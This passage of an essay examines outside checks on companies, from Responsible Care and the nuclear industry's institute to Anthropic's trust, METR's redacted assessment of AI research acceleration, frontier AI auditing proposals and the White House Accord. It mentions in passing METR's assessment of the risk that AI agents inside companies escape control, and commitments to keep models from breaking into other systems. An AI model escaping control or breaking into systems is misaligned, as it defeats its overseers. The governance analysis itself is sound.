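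Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. Pollution was falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise that its emissions had gone down. Responsible Care was worse than the easy body in the example above, because membership was slight evidence that a company was dirtier than average.

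Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later studied data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Both studies rely on self-reported figures, so if members reported more honestly than other companies, they would look worse than they were. Still, neither study supports the claim that the early programme reduced pollution. The association later made certification by outside auditors compulsory.

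In 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a reactor joined. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. Chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

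In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how far the institute would go. In 1987 the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then criticised the utility's management directly to its board, and the utility's top executives left.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply during the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of the decline the institute caused, because the regulator was also tightening its rules and no utilities stayed outside for comparison. King and Lenox had a much better research design for judging Responsible Care than anyone has for judging the nuclear institute.

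The utilities had an unusually strong reason to police one another, since a second accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country. A regulator could also shut a plant if they failed. The institute keeps its detailed findings confidential, so public embarrassment cannot explain its influence, but the people who see the grades can act on them.

### Ethics councils and industry bodies in AI

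The table compares five outside bodies that AI companies have set up or worked with.

| Body | Who pays | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can do if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council (2019) | Google | What Google chose to show it | Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions | Members could resign |
| Partnership on AI | Companies and foundations | What members share | Its own research and guidance | Members can leave |
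| Frontier Model Forum | The AI developers that belong to it | What members share | Technical reports, but no grades for members | Little, since the developers run it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance | What Anthropic and its directors share | It has no duty to file public reports | Replace some of the directors |
| METR | Donors, with access and computing credits from companies | Whatever each company agrees to | Its conclusions, though companies can redact evidence | Say so publicly, or stop working with the company |

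In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts who would discuss its AI principles at four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

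The council would have been a weak check on Google in any case, because it could only advise and Google could close it at will. Its short life also shows that an outside body cannot lend a company credibility if the company's own employees think the wrong people were chosen for it.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It brought technology companies together with universities and campaign groups, and has produced useful work, such as a public database of AI incidents. But Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020, writing that it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. The two also disagreed about facial recognition, which Access Now wanted to ban for mass surveillance.

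When Access Now resigned publicly, it withdrew the credibility it had lent and told other groups what to expect. But it was only one of about a hundred members, so the companies could still point to the rest. Campaign groups in this position would have more influence if several agreed in advance on what would make them leave.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members exchange information about threats and publish reports on how to test models. This helps turn vague norms into specific practices, and safety staff at one company can learn what staff at the others do. But membership is not evidence that a company is careful, because the forum is made up of developers and does not inspect them.

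### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a formal role in its governance. The trust's five trustees vote as a unit through a single special share. They can't sell the share, and they gain nothing when the company makes money. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three.

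The fourth appointment is less secure than that suggests. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors by itself, but its fourth appointee, the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote, needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. It would have to work through the directors.

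The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of shareholders' votes support it. They hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that, in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. OpenAI's staff did something similar to its board in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated.

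Because all seven founders must agree, any one of them could save the trust, which gives it some protection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to gain real control once enough founders have left. But he thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In October 2026 the directors it had appointed were Reed Hastings (known for running Netflix), Chris Liddell (known for managing Microsoft's finances) and Vas Narasimhan (known for leading the drug company Novartis). They know how to supervise a large company, but none of them made a career in AI safety.

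Outsiders also know little about how the trust works. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust's governing agreement was not public in October, and one of its four board seats was vacant at the time. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report on its own risks, but had not done so when he wrote.

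Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh its mission against shareholders' interests, which gives directors some extra freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they distrusted him, and that a charter like Anthropic's is meant to avoid such a situation. Anthropic's directors can therefore delay a dangerous model at shareholders' expense, but little in the structure forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, and the delay would cost them money.

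The trust is modest evidence that Anthropic's founders cared about safety when they designed it, since a purely commercial company would have had little reason to accept it. A case in which the trustees overruled the founders on a safety question would be far more informative, but none is public.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines companies much more closely than a trust or industry body does. It is funded by donations and does not charge for its work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need an AI company's money to survive. But it can see non-public information only with the companies' permission.

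METR's record with Anthropic suggests that it hasn't gone easy on the company to secure another invitation, as an evaluator in this position might. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected, among other things, to how few people Anthropic had surveyed and how it had framed the questions. Anthropic gave METR far deeper access that summer.

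From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, along with a review of the company's August risk report.

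METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. If new models arrive sooner, a company has less time to check the safety of each one.

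KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that Anthropic had set itself a threshold at which AI would double the pace of progress. The company had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from its private numbers.

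Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. Nobody could have been sure which side it was on, since METR's estimate from test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An outsider without access could not have discovered any of this, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access.

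### What the redactions cost

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

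METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. The argument that followed shows why this is a problem. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he calculated an acceleration of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the published test scores. Ord could not examine the redacted evidence, so the two could not settle their disagreement.

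Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is now its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

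This is a serious argument, because a full account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. But withholding that account also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which redactions served which purpose. A second reader whom Anthropic did not choose, such as a government agency, could check whether each redaction was necessary without publishing anything. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests Congress should demand the full report.

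Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That assessment covered a different subject, though, and the reasons for an acceleration are probably worth more to a competitor.

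Approval from an evaluator that would approve of nearly any company means as little as membership of the easy body in the example. METR has contradicted a company that had just given it unusual access, which gives outsiders a reason to take its favourable findings seriously. In October, for instance, it questioned the methods behind another part of the August risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted.

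The arrangement still depends on goodwill. Anthropic chose to invite METR and decided what to withhold, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite an evaluator. METR said that the practices used in an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, would not have been robust to a developer trying to game them. Wider access also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

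### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, and many co-authors have proposed making such scrutiny routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally.

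Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

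Brundage and colleagues want audit results to expire, and each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, because a company can change a model within days of an inspection. They also want boards to receive full reports even when the public sees only a redacted version, which would make the boards' safety committees less dependent on management for information.

The hardest question is who should pay outside auditors, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually clear evidence on it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Working with the state regulator, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new arrangement and left the rest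 under the old one for comparison. For the chosen plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

An AI audit involves much more judgement than measuring smoke, so a biased auditor would be harder to catch and the method of payment might matter even more. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and rules that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an official body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but do not settle on one.

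Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits. But their proposals for supervising auditors would restrict those organisations, which makes it less likely that they are simply promoting their own services.

Barkett and colleagues recommend even more independent evaluators, who don't need a developer's cooperation to get access, take no money from the organisations they examine, and can publish their own findings. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and is separate from both the airlines and the regulator that had come to trust Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Voluntary arrangements can provide independent funding, as METR has shown, but probably only a law can give an evaluator access to an unwilling company.

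### The auditor requirement in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

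- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On paper, this helps safety staff a great deal. The internal team and the auditor would both report to directors who don't run the company, so a manager would find it harder to suppress a warning.

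But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't name an auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. A company could satisfy the wording with an audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels, done by a firm that hopes to be hired again.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committees to meet by then. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. The White House announcement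 left open whether the auditors may publish what they find, which will largely determine how much outsiders learn.

### Allies of internal advocates, or substitutes for rules

An outside body can give an internal advocate's concerns weight that she can't give them herself. When she tells a launch meeting that the company's risk estimate is too low, colleagues can treat this as one employee's opinion. They will find it harder to dismiss the same finding from an evaluator who has seen the data and may publish the result. Managers also have to make time for a scheduled audit, as they do for a launch.

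METR's reports may have had this effect at Anthropic. Within days, according to Rodriguez, the company stated in a stock market filing that it had crossed its threshold for accelerated progress. McCandlish had already said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so he may have welcomed the outside support. But Anthropic was also planning its own analysis and might have reached the same conclusion without METR. Misleading investors in such a filing is also illegal, so the legal rule may have mattered as much as the voluntary review.

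Advocates can use an outside ally only if they can safely talk to it. California's law does not protect them when they do. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR, may also lead other employees to tell evaluators less.

The main argument against these bodies is that companies accepting voluntary checks can tell lawmakers that compulsory ones are unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When they described companies taking fairly modest voluntary steps to protect the environment, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

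Those experiments concerned the environment and measured attitudes, not laws. But the White House Accord fits the pattern uncomfortably well, because it covers most of the leading American developers and arrived while many people were calling for regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the administration had responded to those calls by moving towards corporate self-policing instead.

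Voluntary checks can also prepare the way for rules. Evaluators learn what access they need and which tests are useful, and lawmakers can then require methods already tried. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Nuclear utilities accepted both voluntary and government oversight, and their institute was probably more effective because a government regulator backed it.

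A company's attitude to a law requiring independent audits would help show why it signed the accord. A developer that already plans to hire a demanding auditor would lose little, and its less careful rivals would have to pay for audits too. A developer that signed mainly to avoid regulation would have much more reason to oppose the law.
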